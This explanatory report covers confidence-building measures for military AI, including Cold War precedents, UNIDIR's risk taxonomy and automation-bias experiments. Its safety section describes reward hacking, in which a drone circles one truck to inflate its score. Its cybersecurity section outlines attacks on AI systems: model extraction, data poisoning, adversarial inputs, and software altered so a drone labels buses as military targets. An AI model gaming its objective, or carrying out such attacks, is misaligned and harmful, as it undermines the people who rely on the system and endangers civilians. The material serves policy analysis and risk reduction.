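# Confidence-building measures for military AI: mapping the risks and involving stakeholders

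## What confidence-building measures are

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps that states take, usually voluntarily, to keep mistrust or misunderstanding from leading to a war that neither side wants. Classic examples from the Cold War include a hotline between capitals and advance notice of naval exercises. Since about 2020 researchers, and more recently governments, have discussed whether similar steps could make the military use of artificial intelligence (AI) less dangerous.

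Suppose that two neighbouring countries are in a crisis and a patrol drone flown by software crosses from one into the other. Officers on the other side have a few minutes to work out why. A commander may have sent the drone to test their air defences, its navigation may have failed, or the software may have done exactly what its programmers wrote, on a stretch of coast nobody had foreseen. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), a paper from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes nearly the same case and compares it with a tactical mistake in mission planning, which need not raise tensions. A drone that strays into a neighbour's airspace at a bad moment may have much graver consequences.

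In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, political scientist Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre explained why it is so hard to tell whether a government intended what its autonomous system did. Governments never know for sure whether a rival's human pilot acted on orders either. But a pilot can follow guidance as loose as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" and turn back when something looks wrong. An autonomous system follows its programming, and if the radio link is down, nobody can call it back. So a rival can infer less about a government's intentions from what its drone does than from what its pilot does.

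The drone's owner then has the opposite problem. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that it is difficult to signal that something really was an accident when software is involved. A government lying about an accident would also blame the software.

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Military confidence building measures* includes a repository of measures that states have tried, such as agreed procedures for accidental air intrusions, advance notice of flights near borders, and a direct line between military commanders. None of the entries mention AI.

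### The definition, and the line between CBMs and arms control

The usual definition of confidence-building measures, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, is "planned procedures to prevent hostilities, to avert escalation", to reduce military tension and to build trust between countries. In the short term they should correct mistaken beliefs about a rival's actions and intentions, and over time they may make the relationship more stable.

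CBMs presuppose a shared interest, and Horowitz argues that even competitors want to avoid inadvertent war. A related term, inadvertent escalation, describes what happens when one side acts deliberately and its adversary reacts in a way the first side did not intend. CBMs do little against a government that has decided to fight, beyond making surprise somewhat harder. Puscas notes that they also do not address the root causes of a conflict. A procedure for stray drones, for example, does not settle who owns a disputed valley. She adds that CBMs need not limit a country's development or adoption of AI, which is part of their appeal to governments that would refuse a ban.

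Confidence-building measures (CBMs) can be unilateral, bilateral or multilateral. Puscas counts a national strategy for military AI as an early unilateral CBM, because a government that publishes one signals that it intends to field safe systems. Horowitz's bilateral example is the November 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. His multilateral example is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which sixty countries have endorsed.

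Arms control is related to CBMs but distinct from them. In the CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre use the term only for agreements not to research, produce, field or use certain weapons, or certain features or applications of them. A treaty against armed drones that choose their own targets would be arms control, whereas a promise to telephone when a drone goes missing is a CBM. In 1988 the UN General Assembly called CBMs "neither a substitute nor a precondition" for arms limitation. Experts from fifteen countries, including Chinese, Russian and American officials, quoted that phrase when they drew up measures for outer space in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Transparency and Confidence-Building Measures* (2013). They added that CBMs can contribute to the verification of arms agreements but cannot replace it.

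The line between CBMs and arms control is not always clear. Horowitz and Scharre take their list of what CBMs commonly contain from the scholar Marie-France Desjardins: information-sharing and communication, inspections and observers, "rules of the road" for military operations, and limits on readiness and operations. Those limits look much like arms control. Most CBMs are voluntary, but the space experts found mandatory ones in existing space treaties.

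Nobody can enforce a voluntary measure, and governments may comply selectively, deceive, or change course when domestic politics change. Puscas lists these dangers in the 2022 paper, but she also observes that states have sometimes joined and complied because the measures were not legally binding. In her 2024 report, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, she adds that, according to specialists in other fields of disarmament, an expectation of compliance develops around voluntary measures anyway, and states that abruptly dropped long-standing practices met stern political reactions.

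The CBMs for biological weapons and for outer space sit beside treaties, but Puscas noted in 2022 that military AI had no international instrument of its own. The Secretary-General's advisory board on disarmament concluded in its interim findings that measures tend to lose participants when they stand alone, and that they weaken when states abandon the agreements to which they belong (United Nations, *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters*, 2026). Without a treaty, CBMs for military AI would probably face the first problem but not the second.

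### Kinds of measure

The space experts distinguished between measures that deal with capabilities and those that deal with behaviour, a distinction that matters a good deal for AI. States address capabilities when they exchange information about the satellites they are developing, and behaviour when they warn others before a manoeuvre that could endanger their satellites.

Measures about behaviour seem easier to apply to military AI, since radar can show what a drone does at a border. Other countries can track a satellite's orbit or count tanks from the air, but Horowitz points out that nobody can directly observe how autonomous a system is. In 2021, he and Scharre also suspected that rivals' strength would become harder to judge as military power shifted into software, though they allowed that AI in intelligence work could make it easier.

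UNIDIR's 2024 report sorts CBMs by what they require of a state:

- **Transparency** means sharing information. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention exchange data on their research centres and laboratories.
- **Cooperation** means working together. In UN talks on cybersecurity, states agreed on a global directory of contact points and on tabletop exercises to practise using it.
- **Constraint** means agreeing to hold back. The 1999 Vienna Document, a European agreement, restricts how many exercises with more than 40,000 troops a state may hold within three calendar years.

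Transparency and cooperation measures involve actions for states to take, while constraint measures involve actions to avoid. A duty to announce troop movements could be called a constraint because it also discourages unannounced ones, but Puscas counts a measure as a constraint only if it is explicitly written as one. By that count, states have promoted constraints less often than the other kinds in multilateral talks, and mostly in bilateral or regional deals. Counting implied constraints too would make governments look more willing to accept limits than they have been.

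None of these schemes is standard. The UN repository has five headings, including training and education, and Desjardins's list has no obvious place for cooperation. The advisory board wants governments to consider entirely new typologies, arguing that openness alone no longer guarantees accountability when conflicts depend so much on contested perceptions and narratives.

### Five questions, asked twice

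Classifying a measure does not show whether it would work. The space experts proposed testing this by asking who, what, why, when and how, first about carrying out the measure and then about demonstrating that someone did so.

| | Carrying it out | Showing that it was done |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Who should act? | Who will be able to confirm it? |
| What | What exactly is the measure, and do all parties understand it? | What must a state demonstrate? |
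| Why | What is the benefit? | Do the parties see why confirmation matters? |
| When | When should the step happen? | At what point does confirmation happen? |
| How | By what means? | How does anyone check or validate it? |

Measures for AI run into problems in the right-hand column. If the two neighbours agree to give a day's notice before sending any self-flying patrol drone within fifty kilometres of their border, the left-hand column is easy to fill in. The air force that owns the drone sends the time and area over a military line, so that the other side is more likely to recognise a stray drone as an accident.

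On the right, radar operators across the border can confirm that the flight kept to its time and area. They cannot confirm that the drone flew itself, or that the air force declared every autonomous drone rather than passing some off as remotely piloted. The neighbours might do better to announce all drone flights near the border, whether autonomous or remotely piloted. That measure would be broader than one for AI alone, and each side could check that the other was keeping to it.

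The experts set three further conditions. A measure should reduce the causes of mistrust, other parties should be able to confirm it, and it should be "clear, practical and proven", which they took to mean that at least one actor had already shown that it can be applied and works. The requirement for proof would exclude most proposed measures for a new technology if applied strictly. It also gives some state a reason to go first on its own.

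### What militaries use AI for

AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a single weapon, and Horowitz and Scharre compare it to the computer or the internal combustion engine. Many of its military uses are mundane, such as logistics, assessing unit readiness, recruitment and promotion. Intelligence staffs use AI to process battlefield data faster, and it also has applications in surveillance and early warning. Decision-support systems give commanders analysis, predictions or options without applying force themselves. Other software identifies targets or navigates vehicles. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

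Errors in these uses can have very different consequences. In Puscas's examples, one system sends equipment to the wrong troops, while another prompts an air defence battery to fire at an object that poses no threat. This variety makes CBMs harder to design. The UN Register of Conventional Arms works because governments can report how many weapons they import and export, but AI has no comparable unit to count. A useful CBM will generally have to cover a specific use, such as patrol drones near a border or software in nuclear early warning.

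### How the idea reached the UN

The case for CBMs for military AI developed in academic work. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) argued that states cannot be sure how a new technology changes the unwritten rules of war until they have combat experience with it, and that dialogue could help them learn faster. They drew on the Cold War but thought its measures were unlikely to succeed unless states adapted them to present conditions. A few months later, Horowitz and Scharre discussed possible measures, from academic exchanges to an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, and weighed the drawbacks of each. They offered these as preliminary ideas and did not advocate any of them.

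UNIDIR then consulted governments on the question. In its framing paper of December 2022, Puscas planned a project that would first map the risks, then explore possible measures with a range of stakeholders. She saw a need for it because most states had no national AI strategy and the UN talks on autonomous weapons focused narrowly on those weapons' critical functions. The risk report followed in October 2023 and separated risks inherent in the technology from risks to global security. The final report, in July 2024, set out the typology above, a list of possible measures, and the reactions of government delegates from all the UN's regional groups, whom UNIDIR had surveyed and also gathered for a workshop that May. By then the scope had widened from military uses to AI in international peace and security generally.

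In 2026 the UN Secretary-General's advisory board began a two-year review of CBMs in all fields, including AI. Puscas was among the experts who briefed it. The UN expects the board's full recommendations in June 2027.

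## What earlier confidence-building measures achieved

States have used confidence-building measures for more than sixty years, and that record can inform proposals for AI. It shows fairly well how governments used each measure, but it is much harder to tell whether a measure prevented a war. In *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) defend one of the best-known measures but concede that little public evidence ties it to the absence of accidental nuclear escalation.

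### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. On 27 October Khrushchev had Radio Moscow broadcast his reply because the diplomatic route was too slow. The following June the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, which opened on 30 August 1963. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) attributes the negotiators' preference for text over a telephone line to the greater risk of an outburst, a hasty decision or a mistranslation in a spoken conversation.

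The hotline's first serious test was the war of June 1967, in which Washington backed Israel and Moscow backed Egypt and Syria. Premier Alexei Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged nineteen messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and Johnson used the hotline to explain that the forces he was sending to help were only there to investigate. Kosygin passed this on to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so, so the hotline worked as its designers had intended.

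Another exchange was only partly successful. Egypt accused the United States of taking part in the fighting, and the Soviet press repeated the charge. Johnson suggested that Kosygin check, since the Soviets knew where the American carriers were. The Soviet leadership asked its ships in the Mediterranean and learned that the charge was false, and Soviet media dropped it. But Kosygin never told Johnson the result, and American diplomats kept working to rebut the charge.

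The line also failed in two ways. Neither side used it from 12 May to 4 June, while the crisis was building and a message might have helped most. Then on 10 June, as Israel advanced into Syria, Kosygin used it to threaten military action. Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast but put no counter-threat into his replies. The two sides exchanged six messages in a little over three hours, and Israel stopped fighting that day. Meanwhile a Soviet intelligence officer had instructions to sound out an American official about how Washington would react if Moscow intervened, but they met too late for the answer to matter. Simon and Simon conclude that a very fast channel can outrun the slower ones that supply leaders with information.

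Other leaders also used the hotline to apply pressure. In *Nuclear Hotlines*, Miller (2020) quotes Henry Kissinger recalling that he helped draft a hotline message during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. President Carter claimed to have sent his toughest message over it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Miller thinks the hotline's effect depends on what leaders send through it.

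By the late 1960s ordinary diplomatic channels were at least as fast as the hotline, yet leaders kept using it. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev exchanged thirty messages, only eight of them over the hotline. In *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, Simon and Simon (2020) argue that the hotline had become a symbolic place where adversaries agreed to act for a while as if they trusted each other. They think this works only if both leaders believe there is a crisis, the messages stay private and other sources of trust have run out.

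The timing of Brezhnev's hotline messages in 1973 fits the theory that the line stood for trust. He first used it on 23 October, when Israel went on fighting after a ceasefire that he had worked out with Washington. He used it again on 26 October, after the United States had raised its military alert and Nixon had described one of his private letters at a press conference. In that message Brezhnev dropped his threats and asked Nixon to keep his promises, and within hours Nixon reported that a supply convoy had reached the surrounded Egyptian army. However, the theory rests on two crises that both ended well, and mostly on Western records. American pressure on Israel helped to end both wars. Kosygin's ultimatum in 1967 fits the theory less well, since he delivered it over the hotline.

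### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In 1983 a group led by US Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres in Washington and Moscow that would watch for nuclear incidents around the clock, help to manage them, and host talks on nuclear doctrine. In the negotiations that followed, the American side raised wider roles, including notices of military exercises, but the Soviet side insisted on keeping to nuclear matters. The 1987 agreement delivered much less than the senators' group had proposed. It set up an office in the State Department and another in the Soviet Ministry of Defence, which sent each other the notifications that other treaties required.

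The modest design proved easy to extend. In its first year the American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with Moscow under two agreements. By 2023 it served thirteen treaties and agreements and had more than fifty partners besides Russia.

Gottemoeller, a former senior American arms-control official, and Zhukov rest much of their case on two episodes. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States raised its military alert while the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. The State Department sent a short message through its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center saying that the alert was "not directed at Russia". In 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket, and President Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the cases that control Russia's nuclear weapons. Norway had notified Russia's foreign ministry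 of the launch, but the notice never reached the operators.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that the Russian centre would have delivered the notice. That seems plausible because the centre sits inside the defence ministry, though nobody can test it. The 1995 case is also a warning about CBMs in general, because Norway did what it had promised and the measure still failed inside the government that received the notice.

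In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the use of their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres to cyber incidents. Under the arrangements described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2013), either side could use the centres to ask about an intrusion of national concern. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical data on malware, and a new voice line would connect the White House's cybersecurity coordinator to the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

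The Obama administration first used the cyber line with Russia on 31 October 2016, eight days before the presidential election, according to officials cited in The Independent. In a part of the message published by NBC Philadelphia, Washington stated that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applies in cyberspace and that it would hold Russia to it. An American official described the Russian reply as "noncommittal", according to CyberScoop. The director of national intelligence, James Clapper, later told Congress that the activity against state election systems seemed to have fallen off. The message may not have caused the decline, since Washington had also publicly blamed Russia on 7 October. The governments had set up the line to clear up misunderstandings, but Washington used it to warn Russia about activity it believed was deliberate.

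Between 2017 and 2022, the American centre handled only 26 messages on cybersecurity, compared with about 12,900 under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

Russia suspended New START in February 2023. By that December, officials expected Russia to send less than a tenth as many notifications that year as it had in 2019 (Hammer 2023, *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia*). Notices of ballistic missile launches continued, as did the test messages that the U.S. and Russian centres send every two hours. The treaty expired in February 2026. The link had stayed open after most of the information it was meant to carry stopped. An open link has some value in an emergency, but without that information each side knows less about the other's forces.

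### Ships, troops and exercises

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 addressed a narrower risk, that a collision or misread manoeuvre could turn into a crisis when American and Soviet warships and aircraft shadowed each other closely on the high seas. The agreement restricts what they may do near each other. For example, crews must not aim guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships in mock attacks, and each navy gives advance notice of exercises that could endanger shipping. Complaints go through naval attachés, and the two sides meet every year to review them. Miller says the agreement's purpose is to let the navies sort out mishaps themselves before these reach political leaders.

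The equivalent measures on land developed in stages. At Helsinki in 1975, thirty-five states agreed to notify one another of major military activities and to exchange observers, on a voluntary basis. The Stockholm Document of 1986 made the measures verifiable and tied limits on troop numbers to advance notice. The Vienna Document of 1990 added on-site inspections and a yearly exchange of military information. Its 1999 version limits how many exercises with more than 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks a state may hold in a year, in addition to the three-year limit on the largest exercises. States last revised the document in 2011.

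China accepted comparable terms on its own border. In 1996 and 1997 it agreed with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan to limit military exercises, exchange data every year, reduce the forces stationed within 100 kilometres of the border and allow four inspections a year.

Under the European system, the American centre alone handled about 9,300 Vienna Document messages between 2017 and 2022, nearly all of them incoming. The system did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine in February 2022. The next year, according to War on the Rocks (2026), an American security publication, Russia announced that it would no longer share information about its armed forces under the document. That announcement shows how easily a state can leave the system. The invasion does not by itself show that the Vienna rules were worthless in peacetime, since CBMs do little against a government set on war.

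### Where capabilities are hard to see

Germ laboratories and malware are, like military AI, hard to observe from outside, and the results there are more sobering.

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention submit annual declarations covering laboratories, national biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, relevant legislation, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. Puscas, drawing on a workshop of UNIDIR specialists, calls the submissions scant and inconsistent. Some governments lack trained staff to prepare them, but the specialists considered unwillingness the larger and more persistent cause.

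Declarations can also be wrong. A ministry short of time may enter incorrect figures, or two agencies may fail to coordinate. A government may report no major changes while its biotechnology industry is growing fast, or declare something that contradicts public sources. Most of this is not cheating, but a suspicious reader abroad cannot easily tell, so the declarations can create the kind of doubts they were designed to remove. An AI measure that asked every state to describe its systems once a year would probably have all of these problems, and even fewer officials may be able to fill in the forms.

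Members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) could not agree on definitions for cybersecurity, so its first measures, in 2013, invited each state to share a list of its national terms, with a common glossary as a distant goal. The 2016 measures included contact points in each state, meetings of national experts at least three times a year, and the reporting of software vulnerabilities. States first used the OSCE's notification system in 2020, seven years after the first measures, for the SolarWinds intrusion, a compromise of widely used network software. According to UNIDIR's specialists, many of the technical staff who handle intrusions regard the diplomats' talks on CBMs as a rebranding of standards that their field already had. Puscas nonetheless reports broad agreement that bringing states together was politically useful and reduced the risk of misunderstanding.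 The OSCE's approach to terms is the part most relevant to AI, which has no agreed definition either.

In outer space, states wanted openness about satellites but also wanted to protect military secrets, and their attempts to agree on how to put confidence-building measures into practice dragged on. Meanwhile, commercial operators worked out best practices among themselves, which Puscas calls "unofficial CBMs". These companies had a direct reason to act because another operator's carelessness can destroy an expensive satellite. It is much less clear whether AI companies have an equally strong reason to prevent two armies from misreading each other.

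### Are CBMs oversold?

Marie-France Desjardins, whose list of typical measures Horowitz and Scharre borrowed, warned of "the risks of overselling the process" in the subtitle of her 1996 study *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures*. The worry is that diplomats come to value reaching an agreement even if it makes no one safer. War on the Rocks makes the same complaint about negotiations, which can become an end in themselves and crowd out narrower work with a tangible military benefit.

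Others count the talks themselves as part of the benefit. In *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, Romansky (2025) argues that open-ended talks on CBMs are often the first step towards opening diplomatic channels and keeping them open. This is a fair description of the cyber talks, but the claim is hard to disprove because almost any meeting keeps a channel open. It also does not help in choosing between measures.

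A better reply, suggested by War on the Rocks, is that once a government regularly discloses something, a departure from the habit can give early warning that its intentions have changed. The recent record only partly supports this. Russia sent 677 New START notifications in 2021 and 891 in 2022, the year it invaded Ukraine, and broke off the exchange a year after the war began. Anyone watching only these notifications would have had no warning of the invasion. The later break was informative only about the future of nuclear arms control. A break in disclosure is probably a useful signal only when the disclosures concern the feared action itself, such as troop movements near a particular border.

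### Conditions the record suggests

These cases are few, and people remember several of them because they lasted, so any lesson from them is loose.

The hotline and the risk reduction centres were both proposed before a crisis, and both moved forward after a shared fear of nuclear war. In 1958, the strategist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin suggested to American officials that Washington and Moscow set up a direct line. Kennedy and Khrushchev both showed interest, and by June 1962 each government had made a formal proposal, but the talks stalled. The two sides signed an agreement about eight months after the missile crisis. Nunn and Warner's group proposed the risk reduction centres early in 1983. That autumn a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and Moscow feared that a NATO exercise was cover for a real nuclear strike. The Senate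 took up the idea in 1984, and Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to talks in 1985.

Some earlier measures addressed a specific dangerous situation. The Incidents at Sea agreement covers ships and aircraft that come too close to each other, which officers on both sides can recognize. The communication line that American and Russian air commanders set up over Syria was just as narrow in scope, and Miller cites press reports that they used it as often as ten or twelve times a day. Horowitz drew on this model at a panel recorded in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), where he suggested an incidents agreement for autonomous systems.

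Earlier measures made communication routine. Hotline operators tested the original machine every hour. The Americans often sent baseball scores and the Soviets preferred passages from Russian literature, according to eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*. Gottemoeller and Zhukov point out that notifications in an agreed format are in effect authorised in advance, so a duty officer can send one without waiting for a minister. The message of September 2001 was improvised, but it travelled over a link that staff on both sides were already using every day.

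Confidence-building measures need people who can receive a message, understand it and get it to the right office quickly. No such person handled Norway's notice in 1995, and some parties to the biological convention have nobody trained to complete the forms. The American centre has officers on duty day and night who translate incoming messages at once. For AI, the staff would need to understand both the software and the military setting, and poorer states in particular may struggle to find them.

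States have updated the terms of earlier measures, though sometimes slowly. Washington and Moscow moved their hotline from telegraph cables to satellites, then to fax, and in 2008 to email. They agreed on the satellite link in 1971, but it didn't go into service until 1978. When they revised the agreement on their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in 2013, they removed wording that referred to floppy disks, according to the Arms Control Association. Critics of the declarations made under the Biological Weapons Convention have repeatedly warned that science may overtake the categories on the forms. The parties dropped one form, on contacts between scientists, at a review conference in 2011. Such conferences normally meet only about every five years, and categories for military AI would go out of date far sooner.

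## Mapping how military AI systems fail

A government that promises to warn its neighbours about AI accidents has to know what counts as one. Puscas's *AI and International Security* (2023) classifies the risks that AI poses to international peace.

### How UNIDIR built its taxonomy

Puscas drew on technical and policy literature and on interviews with seven experts, one of them anonymous. Two of the named experts, Helen Toner and Andrew Lohn, had written several of the papers her technical chapters rely on, so the interviews were not fully independent of the literature. She adapted the structure from Gregory Falco and Nicolo Boschetti's taxonomy of security risks to commercial space missions. She notes that every field needs its own taxonomy, but that most taxonomies sort risks by type, source or effect.

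Risk managers often define risk as the likelihood of an event combined with the damage it would do, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology does in its guidance on AI. Puscas instead defines it by how AI may make armed conflict more likely or otherwise harm international security, through accidents and escalation, effects that states struggle to contain, or worsening relations. Her definition does not require estimating how likely an event is. A diplomat can learn from the taxonomy that faulty navigation software matters, but not whether it matters more than hacked software. Puscas did not try to set priorities at that stage.

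She divides the risks into two clusters with three categories each. Puscas, in *AI Risks Taxonomy*, a shorter version of the report, defines them roughly as follows:

| Cluster | Category | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of the technology | Safety | Unintended failures that come from the limits of AI systems |
| | Cybersecurity | Deliberate attacks on AI systems |
| | Human–machine interaction | Harm that arises when people misjudge or misuse a system |
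| Risks to global security | Miscalculation | Wrong readings of a situation or of an adversary's intent |
| | Escalation | Conflicts that AI helps to intensify, on purpose or not |
| | Proliferation | The spread of weapons, and of AI itself |

The clusters are linked because a failure of the technology can lead states to miscalculate. The rest of this account covers the technology.

### Safety: wrong goals and unfamiliar conditions

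Safety failures can occur without any enemy action, and some begin with a badly specified goal. Suppose an air force wants a drone to find military trucks in a certain area. Engineers must translate that goal into a score for the software to increase, say one point each time it detects a truck. During training, the software tries many flight paths, and the training procedure reinforces those that score highest. A drone that circles over one truck and detects it repeatedly may outscore one that searches the whole area, so training may reinforce the circling.

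Researchers call this reward hacking. Puscas adapted the truck example from a well-known story about a cleaning robot that was rewarded for collecting dust and learned to dump it and collect it again. Engineers would probably notice the circling drone in training and award points only for new trucks. Puscas accepts that they catch many such faults this way but argues that they cannot count on catching all of them, especially as systems become more complex.

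Spurious correlations can be harder to spot. A neural network, the kind of software behind most recent AI, finds useful patterns in data by itself, and it may rely on a link between two things that only happened to appear together. Puscas imagines an uncrewed ground vehicle on watch duty that repeatedly detects trees near warehouses and comes to rely on the connection. The vehicle might do well until someone sends it to a warehouse without trees.

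Other failures come from brittleness. A brittle system works well under the conditions it was trained in but may break down abruptly outside them. For example, software trained to recognise ships from thousands of photographs learns regularities in those photographs, and it may miss a ship altogether when the weather changes the picture enough.

Puscas's main military example is a drone that strays across a contested border. Its owners add camera guidance in case an enemy jams or fakes the satellite signal, and engineers train the navigation software on footage from the drone and from simulated flights. Near the border, mountains, lakes and villages crowd the view, the software fails, and the drone crosses over. The protection against satellite interference has introduced a new risk.

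In 2025 Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues warned in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* that a system which meets the standard for use in a desert may not perform as well in snow. Allies also share models and training data, so a system may be used somewhere its makers never considered. Military data are often scarce or biased. Software may treat armed men as a threat where carrying weapons is customary, or mistake a civilian man for a fighter because most of the fighters in its training data were men. These warnings are based on the general properties of machine learning and on civilian experience, and do not establish how often systems now in service make such mistakes.

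Military testing has not yet adapted to AI. Militaries traditionally try out a prototype, run operational tests and then approve the equipment. But Persi Paoli and colleagues point out that an AI system's performance can change with new data, so its owners have to keep evaluating it.

Puscas (2023) noted that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, cope better with unfamiliar input, but that this ability creates its own safety problems. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), AI errors now often take the form of plausible but false output rather than obvious failure. That may be worse for a commander, because an operator can see that a drone keeps circling one truck, but a fluent, false summary of an enemy's movements looks much like a true one.

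### Cybersecurity: attacks on AI systems

Computer security specialists sort attacks by whether they damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Puscas applies the same scheme to machine learning.

- **Confidentiality.** An attacker who can observe how a system responds to many inputs may learn enough to build a close copy of it, or to work out what data its makers used. An adversary could then study the copy for weaknesses.
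- **Integrity.** An attacker corrupts the training data, or alters what the system sees, so that it gives wrong answers. In one experiment researchers made a 3D-printed turtle that image software identified as a rifle.
- **Availability.** An attacker makes the system slow down or stop, for example by giving it inputs that use up its computing power. For a weapon that has to react in seconds, a slow answer may be no better than a wrong one.

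Puscas's military scenario concerns integrity. An armed drone is tracking a convoy of military vehicles. In one version, a third party has broken into the software and changed its categories so that it labels civilian buses as military vehicles. The remote operators are short of time and see a high confidence score, so they approve the strike. In the other version, the attacker cannot get into the software, so they paint military insignia on the buses and disguise the real convoy. The operators see through the trick, switch off the recognition software and have to find the convoy again by other means. Puscas adds that the suspected presence of a third party can fuel mistrust and make it harder to end hostilities.

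Humanitarian law permits some of this deception as ruses of war, provided it breaks none of the law's other rules. Puscas says that changing the software so that it mistakes buses for military vehicles, however, would violate the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters. Because some deception is lawful, governments are unlikely to promise never to fool each other's software in wartime, even if they agree to limits in peacetime.

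Defenders have some lasting disadvantages. They cannot always patch a trained model as they would ordinary software, and may have to retrain it. Training it to resist one attack can leave it open to others or make it less accurate. If many drones share the same code, someone who can take control of one may be able to take control of all of them. But Puscas notes that many attacks are slow and laborious, and that defences can make them more so. Two years later, Persi Paoli and colleagues still described protection against spoofing and manipulation as a problem not fully solved.

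An attack and an accident can also look alike. Puscas writes that operators who are far from the weapon may take much longer to realise that someone has compromised it. A government whose drone has just hit the wrong target may not know whether the software failed or an outsider tampered with it, and its rival will probably want an explanation long before the engineers have one.

### Human–machine interaction: trusting too much or too little

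People can use a system badly even when it works as intended. Operators' trust should be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to automation bias, and too little leads to algorithm aversion, the habit of rejecting good advice.

Automation bias can build up gradually. A system performs well for months, so its operators check it less and attend to other work, and their skills fade from lack of practice. When conditions suddenly change, an operator who has barely been involved has to understand the problem and act within seconds. Some operators then make errors of omission, missing a problem because the system raised no alarm, or errors of commission, following a wrong recommendation. Better software does not necessarily prevent these errors. In research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people made more of them with an aid that was consistently very accurate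 than with one whose accuracy varied.

The best-known military case is the US Army's Patriot air defence system, which in 2003 shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three people. Operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision, the displays were confusing, and the crews had too little training for so complex a system. Personnel had found during earlier exercises that the system could mistake an aircraft for a radar-homing missile, but nobody corrected the fault or added it to the training. The operators had trusted the system, and later investigations did not find them negligent.

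Puscas concludes that the Patriot system itself did not fail, but this is hard to reconcile with the known fault in how it classified aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, give an account that fits the facts better. They describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The Patriot accidents belong under both safety and human–machine interaction. If states ever use a form to report AI accidents to one another, it should let them list more than one cause.

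Too little trust in an automated system can also cause deaths. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

Militaries now rely on such advice much more widely. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that in the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command used its Maven Smart System to bring targeting information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Rules for autonomous weapons may not cover such tools. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the main US directive on autonomy in weapons does not extend to software that generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop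 and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* calls it a myth that the main risks of military AI lie in the technology itself. The Patriot's fault suggests that this is too strong, but the ten-second veto shows why a human in the loop may add little.

### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily 9,016 adults follow a machine's bad advice. They sampled about a thousand people in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The samples were nationally representative except in Russia and China, where they covered only urban adults.

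Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or to an enemy, using a few features such as the shape of the tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to look. In most of the real rounds, they then received a suggestion and could change their answer. The study randomly varied whether the suggestion came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser was described as extensively tested or still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

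People switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. After advice from the AI, their switching rate depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it.

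The results count every switch, including switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so they show reliance on advice but not necessarily overreliance. The right-hand end of the curve is also based on few people, since three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index that reached 0.86, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly.

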